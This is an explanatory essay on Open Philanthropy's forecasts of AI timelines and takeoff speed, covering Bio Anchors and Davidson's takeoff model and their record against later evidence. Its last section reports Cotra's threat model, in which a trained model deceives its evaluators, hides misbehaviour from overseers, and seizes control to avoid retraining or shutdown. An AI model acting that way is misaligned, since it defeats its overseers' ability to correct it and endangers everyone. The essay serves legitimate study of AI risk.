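# Open Philanthropy's analyses of AI takeoff speed and their conclusions for strategy

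## What did Open Philanthropy want to know about the arrival of advanced AI?

Between 2021 and 2023, staff at Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, published a linked set of analyses of how advanced AI might arrive and what to do about it. Holden Karnofsky, then one of its two chief executives, argued that this could be the most important century in human history. Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher, had already estimated when AI might transform the world, and then argued that ordinary training methods would probably lead to AI systems taking control. Tom Davidson modelled how long AI would take to go from a fifth of cognitive work to all of it. Karnofsky later wrote "nearcasting" posts about what a leading AI company should do if transformative AI were close.

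Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and took the name Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) said that it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion and had worked on AI safety since 2015. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, guessed that Open Philanthropy held most of the money in that field. A funder in this position has a practical reason to care when advanced AI will arrive, because it can pay to educate a generation of researchers if the technology is fifty years off but needs people who can start now if it is ten years off.

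The views in these analyses are their authors' own. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) headed the table of his probabilities "Beliefs of the author" and described them as "still massively in flux". A colleague posting as lukeprog wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that "no single institutional view exists" at Open Philanthropy on AI risk.

### Training runs, compute and takeoff

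All three authors had in mind neural networks, which are programs with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. In a training run, a computer tries the network on a huge number of examples and repeatedly adjusts the numbers toward values that would have given better outputs. For a language model, "better" mostly means closer to the text that people wrote. In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a number called the reward, which comes from a game score, an automatic test or a human rater, so it needs no example answer to copy. The adjustments then make highly rewarded behaviour more likely.

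Training runs are usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. *Estimation*, the guide to the research group Epoch AI's database of AI models, also uses this unit. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. Because the numbers are so large, forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so a run of 10^27 FLOP is four orders of magnitude bigger than GPT-3's. Better algorithms also get more out of each operation. In Davidson's example, one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. "Effective compute" is physical computation multiplied by this efficiency.

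"Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from useful to overwhelming, and people have measured it in different ways. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured it from human-level AI to superintelligence. He called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. In a fast takeoff, the world would look fairly ordinary until very late, and then nobody would have time to react.

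Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for continuous progress in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at some valuable task, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one that people are already using. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The word "slow" is slightly misleading, because doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, against 2–3% now, and AI would upend the economy longer before superintelligence arrives than it would in a fast takeoff. Davidson again changed the period being measured, this time to the run-up to human-level AI, because he thought people disagreed more about that period.

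### The most important century

Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* series, published on his blog in 2021, rests partly on an argument about economic growth. If the world economy grew for another 8,200 years at 2% a year, a pace that feels normal to anyone alive today, it would reach about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. Karnofsky concluded that the present rate cannot last. Growth must eventually slow down or collapse, and it may speed up first.

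Karnofsky's explanation of why economic growth might speed up, which he adopted from growth economics, begins with a feedback loop that operated for most of history. More output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas raised output. This kind of loop makes growth accelerate. It broke when richer societies began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer led to more people who could have ideas.

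Karnofsky argued that the loop could be repaired by AI that can do essentially all the human work of research and development. He called such AI PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement." Output could then be spent on computers to run more AI researchers, who would find ideas that raise output, including ideas for better computers and better AI. PASTA does not need to be conscious or have a human-like mind to do this. If the loop closed, Karnofsky argued, technology that people vaguely expect in the distant future could arrive within years or decades.

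Even if growth must reach a limit within the next 8,200 years, it could end in any of 82 centuries, and nothing so far singles out this one. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, made a version of this objection in 2019. He argued that living at the most influential time in history is so unlikely in advance that believing it requires extraordinary evidence. Karnofsky answered that every view of humanity's future is wild. Even if people take 100,000 years to start spreading through the galaxy, anyone alive today lives at the very beginning of the billions of years the galaxy has ahead of it. To avoid that conclusion, one must hold that humanity will never spread at all, which is also a strong claim. This reply seriously weakens the presumption that nothing extraordinary could be happening now, but the series still depends on forecasts of AI to narrow the remarkable period from 100,000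 years to this century.

Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution, at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He drew on several forecasts, which *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* later tabulated. He read surveys of AI experts as implying roughly 20% by 2036 and 50% by 2060. An earlier report by Davidson, based on little more than how long researchers had been trying to build advanced AI, gave 8% by 2036. Cotra's forecast, the third main input, was between these two for 2036 and was the highest for 2100, at about 80%.

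Karnofsky described two ways of deciding how to act on this forecast. In the "caution" frame, the main danger is that people rush to build AI systems whose aims they cannot control, so it is important to avoid racing and try to coordinate. In the "competition" frame, the main concern is who gets there first, because the government or company that leads when PASTA arrives may set the terms for everyone else. Someone who holds the competition frame might therefore want to help a trusted developer move faster, which looks reckless in the caution frame. They might also oppose slowing everyone down, which the caution frame favors, because it might hand the lead to someone worse.

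Karnofsky feared that people would overrate competition by default, but he did not claim to know which of the two considerations outweighed the other. So he could name few actions that were clearly good, such as research on making AI systems do what their designers intend and work to understand the strategic situation better. This was awkward for a grantmaker with billions to spend, and it helps explain why Open Philanthropy's staff put so much work into analysis.

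### Bio Anchors and its record

Of the available forecasts, Karnofsky relied most on Cotra's "Bio Anchors" report, which she had circulated in 2020. She asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and when someone would be able to afford it. She answered the first question using comparisons with biology. One hypothesis based the requirement on the computation a human brain performs while growing up (a median of about 10^28 FLOP). Others based it on training a brain-sized network on tasks with short, medium or long feedback times (about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP), and the highest estimate was based on the computation performed by all nervous systems over evolutionary history. She weighted these hypotheses and projected falling chip prices, rising budgets and better algorithms to estimate when the required computation would become affordable. She put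 the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Alexander's February 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reviewed how this had held up. Cotra had been right that progress would come from ever more computation, and close to right about how much companies would spend on it. She was badly wrong about how fast algorithms would improve. Her main evidence was a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system called AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She suspected that progress toward a transformative model would be slower, and assumed halving times of two to three and a half years. Algorithms at the frontier were getting about three times as efficient every year, which is a halving time of under eight months. Even the study's 16-month halving time would have been too slow.

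Small differences in the growth rate of effective compute matter a great deal. Astral Codex Ten puts the growth that Cotra and Davidson expected at 3.6-fold a year and the actual growth at 10.7-fold. An increase of twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the amount at issue, takes about 22 years at the lower rate and about 12 at the higher. When a later reviewer, John Crox, put the measured rates into Davidson's successor model, it predicted AGI in 2030. Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the component she had studied least. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed this early and complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things.

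Critics disagree about how much this one change fixes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned of AI catastrophe for two decades, rejected the method altogether in 2021. He argued that brains and machines use computation so differently that you can't infer anything about one from the other, and that a new approach to AI would probably make the calculation obsolete anyway. Karnofsky responded in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism attacked assumptions the report did not make, and that the report was valuable because it bounded the plausible dates. He had earlier denied on his blog, Cold Takes, that Bio Anchors was "pinpointing" a most likely year.

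The bounding defence is weak because Cotra's model set its early bound too late, giving less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters' current medians. Alexander notes that no new paradigm has displaced deep learning, and that the forecast barely changes if one drops every anchor except a human brain working on tasks of hours to days. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* counters that estimating the computation AGI needs was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Nobody can settle whether the estimate was wrong until there is an AGI whose training run can be measured.

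### Did long timelines steer the money?

In December 2025, the argument about Bio Anchors turned into one about Open Philanthropy itself. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, claimed that the organisation had held bad beliefs, that these beliefs controlled its funding, and that it had promoted them at the expense of saner ones. He cited Cotra's median of about thirty years and a report in which Joe Carlsmith, another staff member, put the risk of an AI catastrophe at around 5%. He recalled Open Philanthropy personnel telling him in person that these were representative. As counter-evidence, he asked for examples of people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of risk who had steered substantial money, or had the organisation's publicity behind them, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Evidence that the organisation had tolerated dissent would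 not be enough.

The most direct answer came from a commenter in the LessWrong thread under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, who thought that most of the AI safety funding had targeted scenarios with shorter timelines *and* higher risk than Yudkowsky's thresholds. A funder can focus on such scenarios without thinking them likely. If AI comes late or turns out to be easy to control, a grant today changes little, so the money does the most good if AI comes soon and is dangerous. The commenter pointed to a 2016 post in which Karnofsky put the chance of AGI before 2036 above 10% and called this belief important to how highly Open Philanthropy would prioritise the cause. Another commenter, who had worked at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, granted that "~30 year median timelines" and a 10% risk of ruin fairly summarised the organisation's views around 2020, but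 thought that these views had made little difference to technical grants. This commenter also remembered a staff member refusing to share an opinion for fear that grantees would adapt to it.

Most of this is testimony from people who were close to the organisation, and nobody in the exchange gave a count of grants. The 2016 post is better evidence because it is public and was written well before the quarrel. It shows that the possibility of early AI influenced priorities, which is much of what Yudkowsky asked for. He was not persuaded, but his objection was different from the original one and harder to test. He thought that when researchers hear that a funder believes AI is far off and probably survivable, but will pay for some papers just in case, they tend to write papers that do net harm.

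Yudkowsky has a stronger case on publicity. A commenter who had helped to engineer Davidson's model reported that its basic argument existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021, and that the report was nearly final before ChatGPT came out. The report's median date for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than that of Bio Anchors. So the organisation was seriously studying shorter timelines, but the public saw the report only in 2023. Another commenter described a confidential talk in 2018 at which people close to Open Philanthropy said that they took short timelines seriously but did not want this known, in case it drew others into building AI without persuading them of the danger. If the recollection is accurate, the published views lagged behind some private ones by design. However, Karnofsky's estimate of more than 10% by 2036 was public. Yudkowsky saw concessions of that sort as the equivalent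 of a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance of trouble by next week, and had dismissed them in advance.

Yudkowsky had also accused "Oxford EA", the effective altruists around the university, but he seems to have been wrong about them. Toby Ord, a philosopher who used to work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied with the results of an exercise he had run among its staff in 2017. The eight median dates for AGI ranged from 2024 to 2079, and their median was 2034. MacAskill conceded that his own timelines had been too long, and added that nobody should treat him as representative of the group.

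Whether the thirty-year median was a bad belief depends on what event it was for. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, pointed out that Cotra had defined transformative AI as software able to raise world economic growth tenfold, to 20–30% a year. That is at least as fast as the four-year doubling in Christiano's test. An AI could match human professionals at many tasks without meeting Cotra's definition. At the end of 2025, Barnett's own median for AI that would meet it was around 2045.

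## How long would AI take to go from a fifth of cognitive work to all of it?

In a report he drafted in January 2023 and published that June, Davidson estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do a fifth of cognitive work to being able to do all of it. He divided the increase in resources needed to build the more capable AI by the rate at which developers' resources grow.

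Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that happens in the brain, such as a plumber's diagnosis of a leak. He weighted each task by what people earned from it in 2020. AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations could profitably adapt it to the task within a year of making that a priority. It can readily automate the task if there are also enough chips to run a replacement for everyone doing it. He defines AGI as AI that can readily perform essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. At the 20% mark, AI could add roughly $10 trillion a year to the world economy, since world output was about $100 trillion and about half of that paid for human labour. Davidson put the AI of early 2023 at under 1%.

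### The distance

Davidson defined the "effective FLOP gap" as the effective compute needed to train AGI divided by the amount needed to train AI that can readily do a fifth of cognitive tasks. His best guess was a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude (OOMs), and he thought anything from one to eight OOMs was plausible.

Nobody had built an AI that could do a fifth of cognitive work, or one that could do all of it, so Davidson had to rely on indirect evidence. He guessed that two more improvements as big as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 might cover the gap. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times the size of GPT-2's, so two such improvements would take about five orders of magnitude more training compute. He also noted that language models seemed on course to solve some benchmarks with 10,000 times less training compute than others, and that the tasks in a real economy vary more than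 benchmarks do.

Comparing human brains suggests a smaller gap. People with brains 10% larger score about five IQ points higher on average. Davidson extrapolated this, "heroically" in his own word, to a brain ten times larger and got about 120 extra points, which seems enough to cross the gap. A neural network ten times larger might need 100 times the training compute, which suggests a gap of two OOMs. But the comparison puts ability on a single scale, and AI has particular advantages, such as a huge memory and never getting tired, that might let it automate a fifth of the economy long before it could automate the rest.

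If the hardest tasks require training on problems that take a month to give feedback, while easier ones take ten seconds, the gap exceeds five OOMs. But reorganising a workplace around AI that does only part of each job can be so much trouble that partial automation becomes practical only shortly before full automation, which narrows the gap. Davidson's median requirement for AGI was 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and he doubted that 10^27 would be enough for AI to do 20% of cognitive work, so the gap should be under nine OOMs. The estimate of four OOMs is a compromise between these pieces of evidence, none of which is strong.

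### The speed

The effective compute in the largest training run is the product of three quantities:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

Spending, computation per dollar and software efficiency multiply together, so their growth rates add. Davidson assumed that growth would speed up once businesses and governments "wake up" to AI's value, around when AI could automate 6% of tasks. World spending on AI computation would then double about every three years. The computation a dollar buys would also double about every three years at first, and software efficiency would double about every 2.2 years. Once hardware research had sped up, the combined growth would be about 0.4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year.

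Developers can also go faster for a while by using a larger share of the world's existing AI chips for one training run. Growth is then about 0.7 OOMs a year until the share reaches its limit. In Davidson's worked example, the rising share supplies one of the four OOMs. The other three take seven and a half years at 0.4 OOMs a year. The share rises during those same years, so takeoff lasts about eight years. A gap of only two OOMs would take two or three years, because the rising share would cover half of it.

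### What happens when AI helps

That calculation assumes that people build better and better AI systems but never put them to work. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, a simulation of the world economy, drops this assumption. Epoch AI coded the model, built a website where anyone can change the settings, and described the site in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

At each step, the simulation calculates the effective compute in the largest training run and converts it into the share of tasks that AI can perform. With the best-guess settings, 10^32 FLOP corresponds to 20% of tasks and 10^36 to all of them. The simulation then calculates how much AI with that ability adds to software research, hardware research and the wider economy, and uses the result to update the three quantities for the next step. Takeoff lasts about five years when AI's help is included, compared with about 12 when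 it is left out. The 12-year figure is longer than the simple calculation's because the model includes more bottlenecks.

Suppose AI takes over half of all tasks. People move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as much human labour. If AI matches the old human output on its half, total output doubles. In general, automating a share *x* of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1−*x*).

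Developers can also run far more AI workers than the number of people they replaced. How much this helps depends on whether plenty of work on one task can make up for a shortage on another. Economists often describe this with a "constant elasticity of substitution" formula, in which the parameter ρ (rho) sets the strength of the bottleneck. Because people still have to do the remaining tasks, even unlimited AI labour on a fraction *x* of tasks multiplies output by only 1/(1−*x*)^(1−1/ρ). Davidson guessed that ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. Automating 20% of tasks then multiplies output by between 1.25 and about 2, automating half by between 2 and 8, and automating 75% by between 4 and 64. The top of each range assumes unlimited AI labour.

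Davidson applied the same formula to research. This makes the model accelerate, because AI that does more of the research brings forward AI that can do still more. He also assumed that AI research is somewhat easier to automate than the wider economy, so by the 20% mark AI might already be doing, say, 40% of it. The need for physical equipment limits the effect. His "wild guess" was that unlimited AGIs without additional equipment would raise world output only about sixfold, although they would speed up hardware research about a hundredfold.

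### The results

Davidson and Epoch AI then ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each setting at random from a range Davidson had chosen. They redrew any settings that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy. This ruled out many draws that combined easy AGI with a wide gap, and lowered the median gap to 3.3 OOMs. The narrower gap, and the chance that AI research is much easier to automate than other work, brought the median takeoff down from five years to about three.

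| Years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Simulation with AGI at about 10^31 FLOP | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| Davidson's own estimate | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |

Davidson's own estimate has wider tails than the simulation. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mainly because AI might improve in a sudden jump. Otherwise, he lengthened takeoff by about 30% to allow for delays that are not in the simulation. Takeoff is faster if AGI needs less compute, because there is less room for a wide gap between the compute needed to automate a fifth of cognitive work and the compute needed to automate all of it. In that case, the largest training run would also use few of the world's chips when takeoff begins, so developers could expand it quickly.

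Davidson expected superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at essentially all cognitive tasks, less than a year after AGI. Human researchers alone were already doubling software's efficiency about once a year. AGIs would multiply the labour going into that research more than tenfold, and he thought the first doubling after AGI might take a month or less. This part of the forecast is less reliable than the three-year median, because he concentrated on the period before AGI.

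### Gradual but fast

Davidson's model has no sudden jumps. He accepted Christiano's view that progress would be continuous, but not that takeoff would therefore be slow, because continuous progress can still be very fast. He expected the effective compute used in the largest training run to grow more than fivefold each year between 20% and full automation of cognitive work.

For a given AGI difficulty, a slower takeoff also means that AGI comes sooner. Suppose AGI needs 10^36 FLOP. With a gap of four OOMs, AI reaches the 20% mark at 10^32. With a gap of six, it gets there at 10^30, which developers can afford years earlier, so AI starts helping with the research sooner. When Davidson varied the gap in this way, cutting two years off the takeoff delayed full automation by about three. People who hope for a slow takeoff so that society has time to adapt are therefore also hoping for an earlier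 AGI than a fast takeoff would bring at the same difficulty.

All these figures describe what AI *could* do. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes this capabilities takeoff from impact takeoff, which is how quickly AI changes the world. Regulation and caution could spread the impact over decades, even if capabilities grew within months. Davidson expected AI to take about ten years to go from doing a fifth of economic tasks to doing nearly all of them, if it remained under human control. The impact could also come faster than the capabilities. In the extreme case, AI would have almost no economic effect until misaligned systems suddenly seized power, so slow adoption does not show that there is plenty of time.

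World output is a rough measure of AI's impact. Between 1100 and 1913, each doubling took between a third and half as long as the one before, and since then every doubling has taken more than half as long. Davidson expected a couple of doublings during the transition to each take only a quarter to a third as long as the one before. But growth figures arrive late, and AI might become dangerous well before it affects them.

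Davidson thought takeoff speed mattered for strategy partly because a fast takeoff leaves less time between clear evidence of danger and the point of no return. Researchers would also have less time to study AI systems that resemble the dangerous ones but can't yet do serious harm, which he thought would be especially useful work. Progress would have less time to spread, so one company or country would be more likely to gain a decisive lead. If takeoff is slow, AI may transform the world well before AGI, and specific plans made now could be out of date when they are needed. Davidson suggested that building general influence might then be better than making such plans.

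### Objections

Davidson acknowledged that 20% is an arbitrary place to start. He thought 5% would be too low because a single success such as self-driving cars might account for it, and 50% would be too high because AI might already have transformed the world by then. Nobody can directly observe what share of cognitive work AI can do, so forecasters can disagree about whether it has already passed 20%.

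Some critics expect a new method to make AI suddenly much more capable, in which case a smooth relation between compute and ability is the wrong starting point. Davidson found the specific arguments for this unconvincing, but gave about a 6% chance to a jump near human level worth more than ten years of earlier progress. The opposite worry is that progress will be slower. AI took decades to pass through the human range in chess and Go, which makes three years for most of the economy look implausibly short. Davidson replied that the range from beginner to champion is much wider than the range among people who are paid to play, and that the chess and Go projects had less money and no help from AI. This is a reasonable answer, but it doesn't resolve the conflict, and he listed the question as very important for further research.

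The model also leaves out training data, which could slow takeoff if good data is hard to get or speed it up if AI can produce it. Davidson, who has since moved to the research organisation Forethought, still thinks the need for data would not stop AI from rapidly improving itself. *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a Forethought podcast with Davidson and his colleague James Tillman, discusses a related problem. Some of the most important advances in AI, such as the transformer architecture behind today's language models, bring benefits only at large scale. A million automated researchers might therefore miss the best ideas if they can run only small experiments.

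Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, addressed this kind of bottleneck more generally, asking whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress through better algorithms, without more chips. Evidence on how much research effort it takes to improve algorithms suggested that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Training a new system takes months and experiments use a lot of computation, but they found possible ways around both obstacles. When the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, added retraining time to its own model in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the projected takeoff became somewhat slower.

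Delays in adopting AI would also slow takeoff, since AI can speed up research only if researchers use it. Davidson expected these delays to be short in AI companies, which can use their own systems without waiting for regulators or winning over customers.

Whether the feedback runs through software alone also affects who ends up with power. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguished the software loop from loops that run through chip design and chip production. An intelligence explosion that needs no new chips or factories would happen faster and be harder to govern.

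### The forecasts against later evidence

Davidson's growth assumptions were too low. He assumed that software for AGI had recently been doubling only every two and a half years, although most measurements in particular fields gave doubling times of one to two years. He warned that a faster rate would bring AGI forward by two to five years and shorten takeoff. With newer data on compute and algorithms, the Full Takeoff Model gives median AGI dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). GATE, a later model by Epoch AI that estimates the compute requirement in the same way, gives 2034.

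At the actual growth rate in Alexander's review of Bio Anchors, slightly more than one OOM a year, developers would cross a four-OOM gap in about four years without AI's help. That is half as long as in Davidson's simple example. Spending can't rise at its recent pace forever, so crossing the gap without AI's help would probably take longer than four years, but AI's help would shorten that time.

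The AI Futures Project's model extrapolates the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, instead of relying on a comparison with the brain. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures these task lengths. The model then tracks two abilities separately: writing code, and "research taste", or skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. In the December 2025 version, the median case had no runaway growth from better taste alone, because each doubling of AI's contribution to research took 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, each doubling took less time than the last. Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, estimated a 60% chance that superintelligence would arrive within three years after coding is fully automated.

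More detailed models still produced fragile forecasts. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticised the 33-parameter AI Futures Model because changing one parameter could move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project has since added two other ways of estimating that date, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue.

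The best evidence so far about the feedback loop appeared in November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. They now expect AI that makes human AI researchers obsolete to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down.

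Davidson's formula implies that if AI multiplies research output by 1.7, it has automated between 16% and 41% of research tasks. The true share is probably higher, because speeding up overall progress by 1.7 takes more than a 1.7-fold increase in researchers' productivity. AI research may therefore already have passed the 20% mark, even if the wider economy hasn't. Davidson estimated a median of five years to go from 20% to 100% of research tasks, with a one-in-five chance of it taking less than two years. If Lifland and his colleagues are right, the time will be near the fast end of Davidson's range.

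Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, nevertheless said that AI was speeding up research much more than he had realised. He became much more confident that AI research would be automated early, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. Christiano has moved further, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reported that he now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months.

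Davidson estimates that automating even 1% of cognitive tasks would add about $500 billion a year to world output. The leading AI companies' revenue was only about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, although it was growing roughly fourfold annually. Revenue can understate what customers gain, but the difference is large enough to suggest that AI's economic impact is lagging well behind its capabilities.

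Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspected that this lag now explains much of the disagreement about AI risk. Many people who expect AGI within a few years are relaxed about it because they think the physical world will change slowly afterwards. She proposed asking how many years' worth of ordinary progress in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would happen in one calendar year once AI could do all of scientists' intellectual work. Two people who agree on the date of AGI could still want completely different policies if one answers "one or two" and the other "a hundred".

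## Why did Ajeya Cotra expect ordinary training to end in AI takeover?

Davidson estimated how soon AI might be able to do all cognitive work, and Cotra asked what such an AI would do if a company trained it in the most straightforward way. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, published in July 2022, she argued that misaligned AI is more likely than not to take over from humanity if three assumptions all hold.

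The "racing forward" assumption is that AI companies try to train the most powerful models they can, and do not stop before those models could defeat all of humanity. In human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT), a company trains one model on many hard tasks and rewards results that people judge good or that pass automatic checks. "HFDT scales far" is the assumption that bigger models and harder tasks are enough for this method to produce AI that advances science on its own. The "naive safety effort" assumption is that companies work hard to make their models behave well from day to day, but take only basic and obvious precautions against a takeover.

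Cotra found it plausible that HFDT would scale far, though she did not defend that in the post. She adopted the other two assumptions, without asserting them, to work out what would happen if nobody did anything special, because conversations about takeover tended to drift into how people would react to warning signs. She did worry that both might come true, because if one developer races, the others feel pressure to keep up, and the least cautious developer then sets the safety standard. In the comments under *Without specific countermeasures*, she put her probability of doom from AI at about 25%. If a takeover counts as doom, this fits her main claim only if she thought the three assumptions would probably not all hold.

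### How Magma trains Alex

Cotra makes the argument through a story in which a company called Magma trains a model called Alex to do everything a scientist can do at a desk with a computer. Alex receives an image of the screen and outputs the next keystroke. Magma first trains it to predict what comes next in text, video and other data, and then to imitate what people do at their computers.

Magma then trains Alex with reinforcement learning on a huge range of tasks. Alex gets reward for solving hard maths problems quickly, for code that runs efficiently and that reviewers like, for answers that evaluators believe are true, and for business advice that sounds promising or works out well. In some games, Magma gives Alex a chance to cheat unnoticed, and rewards it more for losing honestly than for winning by cheating. Companies already used all of these techniques in 2022, on easier tasks and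 smaller models.

This gives Alex a broad understanding of the world and an ability to make creative plans. Cotra assumes both, since a model without them could not do the research Magma wants. She then infers that Alex will have "situational awareness", meaning that it will understand that it is a trained model, how the training works, and what its overseers see and believe. Magma could hardly prevent this, because Alex reads scientific papers, helps to design other AI systems and gets feedback from people all the time. Facts about its training are therefore about as obvious to it as the fact that dropped objects fall. Cotra compares it to a junior lawyer who knows that drinking with colleagues after work affects who makes partner.

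### Playing the training game

The people who judge Alex's work will sometimes be wrong. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have got more reward for hiding a discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun than for reporting it. Magma's evaluators presumably have blind spots too, and they may also reward flattery and quick fixes that cause problems later. A model that knows about these errors can earn more reward than a completely honest one by deceiving people whenever deception is rewarded more than honesty. Cotra calls this "playing the training game", and she expects reinforcement learning to favour it for that reason.

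This does limited harm in the laboratory. Employees and politicians are often less than fully honest with the people who judge them, and society still functions. But Magma would believe its model was honest and obedient, when the model was actually looking for whatever earned reward.

In the post's appendices, Cotra considers several ways Magma could try to improve the training, and argues that Alex would still play the training game, though differently. If Magma hires better-informed evaluators, Alex can work out what the best evaluators Magma could plausibly employ would believe, and act to satisfy them instead. Magma can also stage fake opportunities to cheat and punish Alex for taking them. That gives Alex reason to be wary, but if it discovers a software vulnerability that no human knows about, it can be fairly sure that nobody planted it. Honesty would earn as much reward as playing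 the training game only if there were no situation in training where Alex could tell that deception would earn more. Even then, honesty would earn no more reward than the training game, so training would not favor the honest model.

Cotra still expected these measures to get rid of most of Alex's everyday problems, such as prejudiced speech or carelessly deleted code, so a company that cared about safety in general might feel comfortable releasing Alex.

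### From deployment to takeover

Magma then releases hundreds of thousands or even millions of copies of Alex, connects them to the internet and has them do research. The copies think faster than people, and the feedback loop that Karnofsky described lets Magma run more and better copies. Soon Magma's staff are like someone from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of everything that happened up to 2022. They keep giving rewards, but they can judge only crude outcomes, such as whether profits are rising and people seem better off.

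While people are in control, Alex gets the most reward by pleasing them and occasionally deceiving them. It can't always get the maximum, because training works only if worse results get less reward. Once the copies of Alex are strong enough, they can get more by seizing the computers that record the rewards, or by coercing the people who enter them, and then defending themselves against anyone who tries to take back control.

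Alex might not want reward. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people ended up wanting companionship, money and prestige. Alex might similarly end up with a jumble of strange motives. Cotra thinks Alex would probably still seek control, because it could pursue almost any motive more easily if nobody could retrain it or shut it down.

She describes takeover as a result of *good* generalisation. AI systems often fail because what they learned doesn't carry over to new conditions, as when an image classifier trained on well-lit photographs is given dark ones. Larger models trained on more varied data usually fail this way less often. But Alex has learned to find whatever strategy earns the most reward, and a takeover happens when this skill carries over perfectly, so making the model larger increases the danger.

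If Alex tries to seize power too early and Magma catches it, Magma gives the attempt a large negative reward and searches old records for similar behaviour to punish. Cotra thinks this would probably teach Alex to avoid anything that people could discover and punish later. It would not discourage a successful coup, because nobody could change the reward afterwards. Magma would see fewer warning signs whether Alex had become safe or was only waiting for a better chance. This step is less secure than the earlier ones, because punishment might instead give Alex a general aversion to seizing power, and Cotra has no direct evidence that Alex would learn to avoid only what people can punish.

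### Does the argument need a fast takeoff?

Cotra set her scenario in the late 2020s and assumed that science and the economy run at roughly today's pace until Magma releases Alex, after which decades of innovation arrive within months. But she thought slower progress was more likely, with different models specialising in different work and companies continuing to train their models for years while people used them. She argued that her conclusion would still broadly hold in that case, and she was not convinced that a softer takeoff would be much safer.

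Part of the argument also applies to a slower transition. Evaluators make mistakes whether the transition takes two years or twenty, and a model that understands those mistakes can benefit from them. The loss of control depends much more on speed. People lose track of what Alex is doing because its copies do decades of research in months. If the transition took twenty years, people could follow more of that research, and each new model would differ less from one they had already studied.

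Cotra acknowledged an important exception, which is that models almost as capable as Alex, if they already existed, might supervise it better than people could. She thought it was far from easy to turn this into a workable plan, and doubted that there would be enough time before the models became too capable to control. A slow takeoff would weaken the second doubt by allowing more time.

A slow takeoff also makes naive safety effort less likely. Companies would have years of experience with models that play the training game clumsily enough to get caught, and might well do something better than punish them and move on. Cotra's exact claim would still hold, because it assumes naive safety effort. But I would expect the overall risk of takeover to be lower if people learned anything from those years.

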